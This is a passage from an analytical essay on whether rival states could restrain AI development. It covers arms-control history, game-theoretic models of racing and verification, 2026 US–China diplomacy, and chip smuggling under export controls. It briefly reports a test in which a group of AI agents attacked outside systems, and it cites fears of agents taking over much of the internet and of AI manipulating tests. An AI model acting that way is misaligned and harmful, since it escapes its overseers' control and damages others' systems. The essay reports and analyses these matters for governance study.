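| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Low so far | Hardly | Many laboratories | Embryo screening | None | One known breach |
| Mirror life, 2024 | Low | Hardly | Nobody yet | Mirror molecules | None | Too early to judge |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | High | Hardly | Many states | Remote control | No single event | No limit agreed |

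A weapon's military value seems to matter most to whether it can be restricted. Scharre and Lamberth report that Watts (2015), in *Regulation-Tolerant Weapons, Regulation-Resistant Weapons and the Law of War*, and the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof both studied the history of weapons law and put a weapon's effectiveness first. A Hoover Institution essay on military AI likewise argues that bans usually collapse once a technology becomes central to military power. Watts also finds that widely deployed weapons resist regulation. This is an example of the entrenchment Collingridge described, and a reason to try for a ban early, before armies depend on the weapon.

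The cases in the table show that governments do not always wait for a catastrophe before acting, as people often claim. Scientists paused recombinant DNA research and states banned blinding lasers without one. The Baruch Plan failed soon after atomic bombs had destroyed two cities, and although a disaster like that attracts attention, it can also prove that a weapon works.

Being able to detect violations matters most when a state has a reason to cheat. The ban on blinding lasers needs no inspectors because few armies want the weapon, whereas the Soviet biological weapons programme grew for years despite a treaty that nobody could enforce. An autonomous drone may look exactly like one flown by a human, and a state could convert one into the other with a software update.

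Scharre and Lamberth add that agreements work better when the rule is simple and militaries can follow it in practice. "No gas" was much easier to follow than the rule states agreed on before the Second World War that submarines should not sink merchant ships without first getting the crews to safety. A submarine that surfaced to do this was easy to attack, so commanders soon stopped.

Nine cases are too few to measure how much each of the five conditions contributes, since even yes-or-no conditions would allow 32 combinations. The comparison is more useful for identifying technologies that would be hard to restrain, and by these standards AI looks like one. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with earlier arms control on eight dimensions and judges AI harder on most of them. The same models and chips have both civilian and military uses, so even if armies agreed to hold back,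 companies would still have a reason to continue. These ratings are the author's own judgment and apply to AI as a whole. A narrow limit, such as one on AI in nuclear command, would rate as easier.

### Did states give up only what they did not want?

The successes may be weak evidence of restraint if states gave up only things they had no use for. Trager says that chemical and biological weapons were easier to ban because some powerful countries considered them less effective than their other weapons. The United States could give up germ weapons with little loss because it had nuclear ones, while the Soviet Union wanted germ weapons and kept them. If every case were like this, treaties would only record decisions that states had already made.

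AI Impacts tries to avoid the problem by looking only for technologies with a large reward. It admits that it has not fully succeeded, because the people who could have used the technology might not have received the reward. A vaccine company that saved a million lives by finishing a month early would have earned far less than the value of those lives. AI Impacts is therefore unsure whether the temptation in its cases was closer to $10 billion or $1 trillion. AI companies can expect to keep much more of the value they create.

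Nuclear weapons are the best example of governments giving up a technology they had wanted. Sweden, South Korea and Taiwan all worked towards a bomb and stopped, and South Africa gave up bombs it had already built. But South Korea and Taiwan stopped largely because the United States, which protected them, insisted. Trager's rule is that arms control generally does not happen when it "limits the power of the powerful", and the Non-Proliferation Treaty fits this rule well, since it let the five strongest military powers keep their weapons. A limit on the most advanced AI would be harder, because it would have to restrain those leading its development.

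What a state wants also depends on what its rivals have. The main naval powers valued their battleships highly, but they limited them in the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 because each wanted to avoid an expensive race with the others. The limits lasted until the mid-1930s. Scharre and Lamberth describe a state's interest in arms control as a balance between keeping a weapon for itself and denying it to an enemy. On this view, a state may willingly give up something valuable, provided others do the same and it can be sure they have.

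The selection problem therefore weakens the evidence but doesn't make it useless. The bans on weather weapons and blinding lasers are very little help in judging whether states would give up a technology that could transform their economies or armies. The nuclear and naval cases are more helpful, but the limits in them were partial or temporary. No case shows every great power permanently giving up something it believed to be decisive.

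### Slowing a technology without stopping it

Partial limits can still do a lot of good. If 25 states had nuclear weapons, there would be 300 pairs of nuclear-armed states, compared with 36 today. Most pairs would never come close to war, but there would be many more chances for a crisis or an accident and more stockpiles for thieves to target.

Restricting the use of a technology can also slow its development, because people usually learn to make things more cheaply by making more of them. AI Impacts thinks this happened with nuclear power. Until about 1970, each doubling of total capacity lowered the cost of new plants by a fairly constant fraction. Then regulation and public opposition reduced the number of plants being built, which gave engineers fewer chances to improve the designs. If each doubling cuts the cost by a fifth, for example, ten doublings reduce it to about 11 per cent of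 the original, but five reduce it only to about 33 per cent. Restrictions could slow a dangerous technology in the same way, though AI Impacts is unsure how far this applies to AI, which a company can improve in its own laboratory without selling it widely.

Informal restraint can end quickly. For decades, climate scientists treated geoengineering research as almost taboo. AI Impacts reports that the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo in 2006, and that within two years the number of papers had grown more than twentyfold. Demand for the research had persisted through the delay, which may have left people less prepared to judge whether geoengineering was safe.

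The value of partly holding back a technology depends on how its danger grows. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies increased with how much people built, so two nuclear power plants are roughly twice as risky as one. A single powerful AI system, however, might threaten the whole world. Limiting the number of nuclear states to nine has made the world safer, but limiting the number of such AI systems to nine would not be enough.

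## Would rival states keep to a shared limit?

A shared limit on AI would depend mainly on the United States and China, whose companies build nearly all of the strongest models. Game theory can help work out when two rival states would comply and how good their checks on each other would have to be.

### A game played every year

Suppose two states each choose every year whether to keep to a limit or race. The table gives their gains for the year, with state A's first.

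| | B keeps to the limit | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps to the limit | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| A races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If the two states play only once, each gains more by racing, whatever the other does. Both therefore race and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each if both had kept to the limit. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

If the game continues, each state can respond to the other's cheating. Suppose each keeps to the limit until it sees the other racing, and then races from then on. Let δ be the weight a state puts on next year's gains, compared with 1 for this year's. A state that always complies gets 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + …, which equals 3/(1 − δ). If it cheats and the other state notices after one year, it gets 5 once and 1 in every later year, which equals 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good as cheating when δ is 0.5 or more.

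If the other state takes two years to notice, the cheating state receives the payoff of 5 twice. Complying is then the better choice only if δ² is at least 0.5, so δ must be at least about 0.71. With a five-year delay, the minimum rises to about 0.87. A leader who expects to be out of office by the time anyone notices may not value the future that highly.

The checks can deter cheating without being certain to detect it. Complying is still worthwhile if the other state's chance of noticing a violation in any given year is at least (1 − δ)/δ. For a δ of 0.9, this is only about 11 per cent, because a state that keeps cheating risks being caught every year.

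Racing for ever is a crude punishment because a single false alarm would end the agreement. If the chance of a false alarm were 5 per cent each year, the agreement would last 20 years on average even if nobody cheated. A real pact would need time for investigation and smaller penalties for smaller breaches, but both would also make cheating more tempting.

### When one side could win outright

The threat of punishment deters cheating only if the cheated state can still carry it out. A technology that gave its owner a decisive lead, such as the ability to disable a rival's weapons, would leave the rival unable to punish the cheating later. A state certain of getting such a lead would therefore have the same reason to race as in a game played only once.

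A less extreme case is more useful. Suppose each year of cheating brings some chance of a decisive lead, after which the cheat gets 5 a year for good. For a δ of 0.9, the checks would have to be this reliable:

| Chance of a decisive lead from each year of cheating | Chance of detection needed each year |
|---|---|
| None | 11% |
| 10% | 23% |
| 30% | 59% |
| More than 44% | No level is enough |

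If the chance of a decisive lead is above 50 per cent, no agreement of this kind can hold, however patient the states are.

Nobody knows which row describes AI. People who expect AI to take over AI research will see a high chance of a decisive lead, because a developer slightly ahead would have better artificial researchers and could pull further away. Those who expect rivals to copy each breakthrough within months will put the chance near zero. Faster progress also means a state that breaks the limit could gain a larger lead before it is detected. Under METR's older estimate, the length of tasks AI can do doubles every seven months, so a model a year ahead could do tasks about three times as long as its rival's. Under the newer estimate of 3.6 months, they would be about ten times as long.

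### Does more information make a race safer?

A decisive lead is less attractive if the race might kill the winner too. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of precaution, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's technology works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, a disaster is worth 0 to all, and a rival's safe win is worth 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 1, a team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

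If two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader sets its precautions at the capability gap divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. If the leader were any more careful, the other team would gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. With an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 90 per cent when the gap is 0.1 and 40 per cent when it is 0.6.

The next table gives the average chance of disaster when two teams' capabilities could fall anywhere between 0 and 1.

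| What the teams know | Enmity of 1 | Enmity of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Both | 67% | 42% |

The teams are safest when neither knows its own strength or its rival's. A team that knows it is behind cuts its precautions to catch up, and a leader that sees a close rival cuts its own to stay in front. But with moderate enmity, two teams that know each other's strength are safer than two that know only their own, because a leader that sees its rival is far behind can be careful and still stay ahead. Inspectors might therefore do harm by revealing that a race is close, and it would be safer for them to report only whether each side is within the limit. An agreement to share the benefits would also help, by reducing what the loser stands to lose.

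In the model, everyone knows how dangerous it is to skip precautions. Learning about the danger can also help or hurt. If the first game is played once, and any racing brings a chance of a disaster that lowers each state's payoff by 20, then racing against a state that holds back is worth 5 minus 20 times that chance. This is less than 3 if the chance is above 10 per cent.

Suppose both states put the chance at 15 per cent, so each holds back as long as it expects the other to. They think the true figure is equally likely to be 0 or 30 per cent, and a study then shows which it is. If it is 30, they keep holding back and get a payoff of 3. If it is 0, they race and get 1. The study therefore lowers their expected payoff from 3 to 2.

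Now suppose both states think there is a nine-in-ten chance that racing is harmless and a one-in-ten chance that it causes a disaster half the time. The average danger is 5 per cent, so both race, and each has an expected payoff of 0. Learning the truth raises that payoff to 1.2, because they would stop if the danger were real. Research into a technology's dangers is therefore most useful to states that are already racing. If states are holding back out of fear, evidence that the technology is safe can restart the race, though other people may benefit from the competition if the technology really is safe.

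### What inspectors could see

States can check whether others are keeping to a limit only if breaking it leaves traces. The most visible parts of AI development are chips and electricity. A training run of 10²⁶ calculations would take 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips about a month and draw roughly 140 megawatts, enough for more than 100,000 American homes. A site that size needs its own substation and rows of cooling equipment. Epoch AI already estimates the power of large data centres from satellite pictures and building permits.

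A run of 10²⁴ calculations, the limit in the MIRI draft treaty, would need only 1,000 chips for a month and about as much electricity as a hospital. Satellites would be little use for detecting it. Inspectors would have to count chips as they left the factory and track them afterwards, and some chips are already missing from any such count. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, says that most of China's computing power comes from American chips that it has smuggled in or uses remotely, though he gives no source. China also makes its own chips, but in June Feith (2026) told a Senate committee that Nvidia's leading chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Chinese-made chips are therefore a small problem for inspectors today, but the problem would grow if Huawei caught up.

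Finding the chips is easier than learning what they are being used for. The same cluster can train a new model or answer customers' questions. Inspectors could ask a developer to keep records of its calculations and re-run a random sample on trusted machines, which would show whether the declared work matched the real work. But a developer would worry about spies, and rival states have never tried this with each other. Reinforcement learning also makes training harder to distinguish from ordinary use, because the model spends much of its training producing answers.

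Other breaches might leave no trace outside the building. A finished model with a trillion parameters fits on a portable drive, and a more efficient algorithm is no easier to detect. Inspectors would have to rely on whistleblowers, interviews and spies to find either, as they sometimes have with nuclear programmes.

Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* argues that technical tools for checking compliance could let both countries slow down without naively trusting each other. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. The capacity they had in mind included such tools. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, the employees wrote that companies were close to fully automating this research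 and that doing so would pose serious risks. Building the capacity to slow down takes longer than promising to do so. IFP recommends that the United States use its talks with China to prepare ways to check compliance.

### What companies and governments agreed in 2026

On 12 September 2026 the head of Anthropic called for slower AI development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He gave two reasons: AI was increasingly building its own successors, and a group of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during a test, including those of the AI company Hugging Face. He feared that within six to 12 months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much from them, but that an extra year or two now would greatly reduce the risk if developers used it for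 safety work.

His plan has three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the same sort of access as employees.
2. Companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Amodei said parts of the second would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back their products.

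Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that other leaders quickly joined the call. Karpf (2026) noted in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX had responded favourably, but that is much less than a commitment. Karpf also pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. He questioned whether the industry should police itself at all.

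World leaders discussed the subject at the United Nations just over a week later. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of AI, described the week in *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026). Twenty-two countries, led by Finland and Norway, declared that AI must stay under human control. The secretary-general, António Guterres, called for "responsible pacing". President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. The next day Altman and Amodei asked the Security Council for international cooperation and common standards for testing models.

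Trump was more willing to deal with China directly. He and Xi Jinping agreed in May to hold government talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that officials from both sides discussed AI again shortly before Xi visited Washington in September. At the end of that visit, the White House announced a regular "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, and a channel for reporting serious incidents. Both governments confirmed the channel, but the summit brought no major breakthroughs, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) says neither side explained what kind of incident would justify using the channel.

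On 29 September, Trump and six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement covering internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*). Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as pressing ahead and self-policing.

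In a speech on the 10th about the November talks with China, Treasury secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods of testing models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that it was still unclear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

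Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent stressed afterwards that both leaders had agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, mentions no results from the dialogue on AI risks. The agreement goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. But neither government has explained how the new agreement will work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). As with autonomous drones, an outsider would struggle to tell whether a person had really made the decision.

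| Date in 2026 | Promise | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic will give outside evaluators employee-like access | Anthropic, by its own choice |
| 21 September | 22 countries declare that AI must stay under human control | Nobody who builds the strongest models |
| 25 September | The United States and China will hold talks and report serious incidents | Both governments politically, with no limit on AI |
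| 29 September | Six companies will use internal controls, audits and board oversight | Nobody legally |
| 19 November | Humans will take part in major military decisions | Both leaders politically, with no announced way to check |

None of these promises requires a state to develop AI more slowly. Anthropic has most clearly followed through on its promise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, Amodei says the company has begun working with the evaluators. He proposes a law that would extend this practice to other companies and set speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

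States that use the incident channel to warn each other about accidents are less likely to mistake an escaped agent for a deliberate attack, and the officials who run it would be well placed to handle later disputes about compliance. But the channel depends on each state choosing to report, so it does not help detect a state that wants to hide something.

### Negotiating from ahead

American officials have said openly that they want to keep their country's technological lead. The Straits Times reports that when Trump agreed to the incident channel, he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent told CNBC that a technological lead was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. That same week, the Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies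 rent in other countries. Ng (2026) reported in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that the leaders spoke warmly but did not resolve the dispute over chips.

Mahmood says some American policymakers want to extend their country's lead over China, which he puts at six to 12 months, to as much as two years before they negotiate. They hope China will then prefer an early deal to a worse one later. He names none of them, so this is weak evidence about American policy, but the reasoning is coherent. In Armstrong's model, a bigger lead also lets the leader take more precautions without any agreement.

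A bigger gap could also make a pact harder to reach. The leader has more to give up, and the trailing state has more reason to fear that the leader is about to win outright. Mahmood argues that past arms control worked between equals, or when a weaker state accepted a disadvantage because it knew it could not win. He finds no case of unequal states agreeing to limits that either removed the leader's overall advantage or held back the weaker state's development. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 is at least a partial exception. Japan accepted three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States or Britain, but it resented the ratio and withdrew in the 1930s.

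A short lead also limits what American companies can do alone. Amodei wants an extra year or two for safety work. If the lead is six to 12 months and Chinese developers keep going at full speed, slowing down for that long would use it up. His second step therefore depends heavily on his third, or on export controls that slow China as well.

### Can a pact work without trust?

Thierer, who prefers soft law to binding treaties, believes that no state will forgo an advantage in a technology as important as AI. If he is right, a government might sign a limit to slow its rivals and secretly continue its own work, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The events of autumn 2026 fit his view fairly well, since the two governments agreed to talk but not to slow down.

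Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts most of that description but not the conclusion. She is a fellow at Harvard's Kennedy School and used to run Israel's authority against money laundering. She thinks the two countries could disagree about censorship, privacy and military AI and still share an interest in not losing control of their systems. She would have them agree in advance on warning signs that would require each side to slow or pause specified kinds of work, rather than negotiate a permanent speed limit. The signs might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, or more sophisticated attempts to manipulate tests. She says that perfect checks are impossible, but that states could make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that complying becomes the rational choice.

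The repeated game supports her last point, as long as a decisive lead is unlikely. However, one of the signs in her trigger rule is hard for outsiders to check. They can see a jump in chip use, but only the developer can easily measure how much of its research is done by AI. Amodei's evaluators could measure this inside a company, but as Wagman says, that does not solve the problem between states. China would have little reason to believe an American evaluator's report on an American company.

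It is also harder to deter great powers from cheating by threatening penalties. The Financial Action Task Force, an international body, publishes lists of countries with weak controls on money laundering. Banks treat those countries with suspicion, which hurts their economies, and this has pushed many smaller states to change their laws. The United States and China could do each other serious economic harm too, but they already do so over other disputes, and a threat is less effective if the other side expects to suffer anyway.

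Others think warning signs are not enough. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, wants a ban now, without waiting for another warning shot. *A Narrow Path*, a plan he wrote with three colleagues in 2024, proposes that states prevent superintelligence for 20 years. They would prohibit AI that improves AI and AI that can break out of its environment, and license the larger training runs. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a shorter demand, which tens of thousands of people soon signed. It calls for a prohibition until there is strong public support for building superintelligence and broad scientific agreement that it could be safe.

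A ban has an advantage over a limit that moves, because states do not have to keep renegotiating it while one of them is ahead. Whether they would obey it depends mostly on what their leaders believe. If two rival governments were both convinced that superintelligence would probably kill its makers, neither would have a reason to cheat, and the ban would need little enforcement. If both thought they could control it, each would expect to gain enormously by cheating, and the ban would need the strictest checks. The most dangerous combination may be one frightened government and one confident one, because the first would keep to the ban while the second raced to build superintelligence. Campaigners who try to persuade officials of the danger are therefore also helping to make a ban enforceable.

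A treaty is not close. The Center for American Progress, a think tank associated with the Democratic Party, said before the September talks that nobody should expect one. It still wanted the two governments to discuss losing control of AI and how to moderate the speed of its development, because recent incidents might have made both more willing to listen. Mahmood also sees some hope in a warning from China's intelligence chief that AI threatens the Communist Party's rule.

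Aguirre wants every state to license AI companies and bar those that fail basic safety requirements from its market. The 22 countries that signed the September declaration could do this without the consent of China or the United States, the two countries that can build the strongest models. The threat of exclusion would put pressure on companies that depend on foreign customers, but much less on a military laboratory that has none.

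## Does control provoke the resistance that defeats it?

Rival governments might resist a limit on technology, and so might companies that may lose sales, researchers who may lose their field, and customers who may want the product. According to Premise 5 of the sceptical argument, this resistance will defeat a worldwide control unless governments make the control so strong that it becomes dangerous itself.

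The GW Regulatory Studies Center uses the term "reactive" risks for the dangers that arise when a technology's makers or users respond to a rule by evading or opposing it.

A control can provoke resistance and still work. If an export ban cuts a country's supply of a product by 100 units and smugglers bring in 30, the ban still reduces supply by 70. The ban defeats itself only if the reaction restores at least 100 units. People can react in at least five ways, each with a different cause.

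| Reaction | How a control causes it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Scarcity raises the price, which rewards people who break the rule | Smuggled AI chips |
| Relocation | The rule covers one place, so people move the work to another | Chinese engineers using data centres in Malaysia |
| Substitution | People who cannot buy a product have more reason to make their own | Huawei's AI chips |
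| Political backlash | People who bear the cost organise to weaken or repeal the rule | The end of Prohibition in the United States |
| Radicalisation | Harsh enforcement turns some people violently against the authorities | Internment in Northern Ireland |

American controls on AI chips are the best current test of the first four. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to China, changing the rules several times. The controls are a harsher test than a treaty would be, because one state imposed them on a rival. Selling smuggled chips is not illegal inside China, but if China had joined an agreement, its own police would be expected to stop the trade.

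### Smuggling

A ban reduces the supply of a chip but not demand for it, so the price rises. In June, The Next Web (2026) reported that a crackdown on smuggling had pushed the Chinese price of a server with Nvidia's B300 chips to about $1 million, nearly double the American list price. At that mark-up, a smuggler who paid the list price would roughly break even if customs seized almost half the shipments, leaving aside fines, prison and other costs. But the crackdown also hurt buyers, since a Chinese company with a fixed budget could afford only about half as many servers as it could at the list price.

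The agency that enforces the ban has had little money to do so. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the American think tank CNAS, estimates that smugglers made about $140 million in just three reported cases. The agency's yearly budget for enforcing all export controls was $55 million.

Smuggling grew quickly. CNAS (2023) guessed that only hundreds of controlled chips, or perhaps a few thousand, would reach China that year, but predicted larger operations in the future. CNAS later put its median estimate for 2024 at 140,000 chips. The researchers modelled two routes, small orders through shell companies and large ones through cloud companies acting as fronts, and used known cases to set the size of each.

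Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the scale of chip smuggling into China in two ways, both expressed in H100-equivalents, the computing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. For the export side, researchers listed 12 alleged cases involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. For the Chinese side, they multiplied the likely number of sellers by the amount each sells.

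| Estimate | Period | Median | 90 per cent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, from alleged cases | To the end of 2025 | 530,000 | 180,000 to 1.6 million |
| Epoch AI, from sellers in China | To the end of 2025 | 700,000 | 230,000 to 2.3 million |
| Epoch AI, combined | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The combined figure would be about a third of China's computing power for AI. It depends heavily on the share of smuggling that investigators detect, which the researchers estimate at around a quarter, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Two cases make up almost 90 per cent of the alleged total. In one, American prosecutors accuse people tied to the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of equipment. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. Nvidia's inspectors could account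 for about 86,000 of them. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Epoch AI says it is possible that none of the missing chips went to China.

Trade records are a separate way to estimate chip smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. C4ADS (2026), an American research group, traced only 50 individual shipments, worth about $13.4 million, but says its figures almost certainly understate the trade.

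On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee that he now believed people were smuggling computers containing his company's chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had publicly acknowledged smuggling to China. He said Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that inspectors had the impression Megaspeed did not want them to look at some of the boxes. Huang maintained that Nvidia had followed the law. His admission is good evidence that smuggling happens, because it embarrassed his own company, but it does little to narrow the estimates of how much.

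Evasion of the chip controls has so far led to more control, and the senators did not conclude that the controls were hopeless. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, wants the door to China "slammed shut" and asks whether companies can be trusted "without perpetual oversight". Nvidia has introduced software that helps locate its chips, and a bill before Congress would require companies to verify that chips stay where they are allowed to be. This case fits the second half of premise 5 better than the first.

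### Is evasion good for the rules?

Some people think a certain amount of evasion is healthy. Thierer (2020), in *Humanism, Ethics, and Responsible Innovation*, a chapter of his book on "evasive entrepreneurs", argues that innovators who get round the law can be of great value to society. The book opens with a remark by the economist Albert Hirschman that people's ability to leave helps restore the quality of government. Ride-hailing is a familiar example of evasion. Companies began operating in many cities whose taxi rules arguably forbade them, and many of those cities changed their rules once passengers had come to rely on the service.

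Evasion shows officials how much people will pay or risk for something they can't legally have, but not how much it harms everyone else. Buyers in China would pay $1 million for a server whether or not the models they trained on it were dangerous. Smugglers and ride-hailing companies put the same pressure on the rules they evade, so a government that relaxed every evaded rule would weaken good rules along with bad ones.

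Thierer limits his argument in a later paper, where he says that precaution is most justifiable when harm is highly probable, immediate, irreversible or catastrophic, and that existential risks need regulators' attention sooner than other concerns. The sceptical argument is about these harms, so even a strong defender of evasion leaves room for controls on them. He would still want critics to show that the harm is real and that their remedy would work.

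### Moving the work elsewhere

Relocation can be legal. In June 2025, Fortune (2025) described a Wall Street Journal report that Chinese engineers had flown to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to train AI models on Nvidia chips in data centres there and take the models home. Epoch AI's smuggling figures exclude such remote use, which American rules have generally permitted, with restrictions on who the customer is and what the chips are for.

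AI development is unusually easy to relocate because its inputs and products are information. A company escaping a ban on a chemical process would have to build a new factory abroad and ship the product back, but an AI developer can rent computers abroad, and a few people can carry the resulting model through an airport.

Relocation undermines national rules more than global ones. If every state with large data centres enforced the same limit, engineers would have nowhere else to go. But as more states join, the remaining ones can charge more for access, so they gain more by staying out. The last states to join a treaty may therefore be the most expensive to recruit.

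### Building a substitute

Before the controls, Chinese AI companies had little reason to buy from Huawei, whose chips were slower and harder to program. Once a rule change in Washington could cut off their supply of Nvidia chips, a worse chip with a dependable supply became more attractive. Every sale then gave Huawei money and experienced users, which helped it improve. An article in Tech Policy Press makes a version of this argument and concludes that the controls have delayed China but may leave it a stronger competitor.

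CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a projection that Chinese companies will supply half of the country's AI chips in 2026. Park's *The Great Decoupling* puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market at 39 per cent in 2024 and a projected 8 per cent in 2026.

These are shares of a market that the controls have made smaller, so a substitute can win most of its home market and still be very scarce. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 per cent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and that the figure could stay around 1 per cent through 2028 if Huawei has only Chinese-made memory. Huawei's main problem is a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that feeds data to an AI chip. American controls restrict this memory too.

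Substitution can also continue after a control is relaxed. The Trump administration approved sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to ten Chinese companies, but the Chinese government objected, having decided to protect its own chipmakers. Nvidia had not sold those companies any H200s by mid-May 2026, according to Brookings. But Epoch AI thinks Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least the next few years when they can get them, so there is still demand for smuggled chips.

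Companies can also replace hardware with better software. Internet Governance Project (2026) lists this as one of three loopholes in the controls, along with China's own chips and the diplomatic divisions that arise when the United States sorts countries into tiers of access. A developer with few chips has a strong reason to find methods that need less computing power. If it publishes those methods, developers everywhere can use them, including those the controls were never meant to restrain.

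Many Chinese developers also release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes growing use of open-weight models that need relatively little computing power. The Record reported in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (November 2026) that Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor had adopted Chinese models, which are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The Republican chairs of two House committees called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

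The controls may have encouraged Chinese companies to publish their models. A company without enough chips to serve foreign customers can still win users by letting them run the model on their own machines. But it may also publish its models to attract engineers, or to reach foreigners who are reluctant to send data to China. Some American companies have published theirs without facing any shortage of chips. The spread of Chinese models shows that the controls did not keep China's AI industry from competing abroad, but it is much weaker evidence that the controls caused the industry's success.

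### Would China have done it anyway?

Whether the controls backfired depends on what China would have done without them, and China's chip ambitions are older than the controls. In 2014 its government set up a $26.1 billion fund to help it lead the world in every part of the chip industry by 2030, according to Contrary Research. The Cipher Brief cites an industry estimate that state support will total well over $150 billion between 2014 and 2030. Huawei would probably have made AI chips even without the controls.

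The controls more plausibly changed who bought them. A government can pay for a factory more easily than it can make private companies use a product they consider inferior. The Cipher Brief also reports that spending on chipmaking equipment rose by more than 53 per cent in early 2025, while overall investment in chips fell slightly. This pattern is consistent with the controls having made self-sufficiency more urgent, but subsidies or stockpiling could also produce it.

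Successful Chinese models are not clear evidence that the controls failed either. The hedge fund High-Flyer, which created the AI company DeepSeek, had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips by mid-2022, before the controls began, according to CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. CNAS looked at 22 notable models that were developed entirely in China by 2025 and whose hardware was known. Only two were trained on Chinese chips.

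By a rough calculation from Epoch AI's figures, China had about 1.2 million H100-equivalents from legal imports and its own factories at the end of 2025, out of some 22 million worldwide. Smugglers added about 660,000.

| Share of world computing power China would have had without controls | Amount the controls kept out before smuggling | Share of that amount restored by smugglers |
|---|---|---|
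| 10% | 1.0 million | 66% |
| 20% | 3.2 million | 21% |
| 30% | 5.4 million | 12% |

Before the rules became stricter in October 2023, China brought in a fifth to a quarter of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, so the middle row may be closest to the truth. If so, smuggling weakened the controls but did not come close to defeating them. The calculation leaves out chips rented abroad and assumes that Chinese factories would have made the same number of chips with or without the controls.

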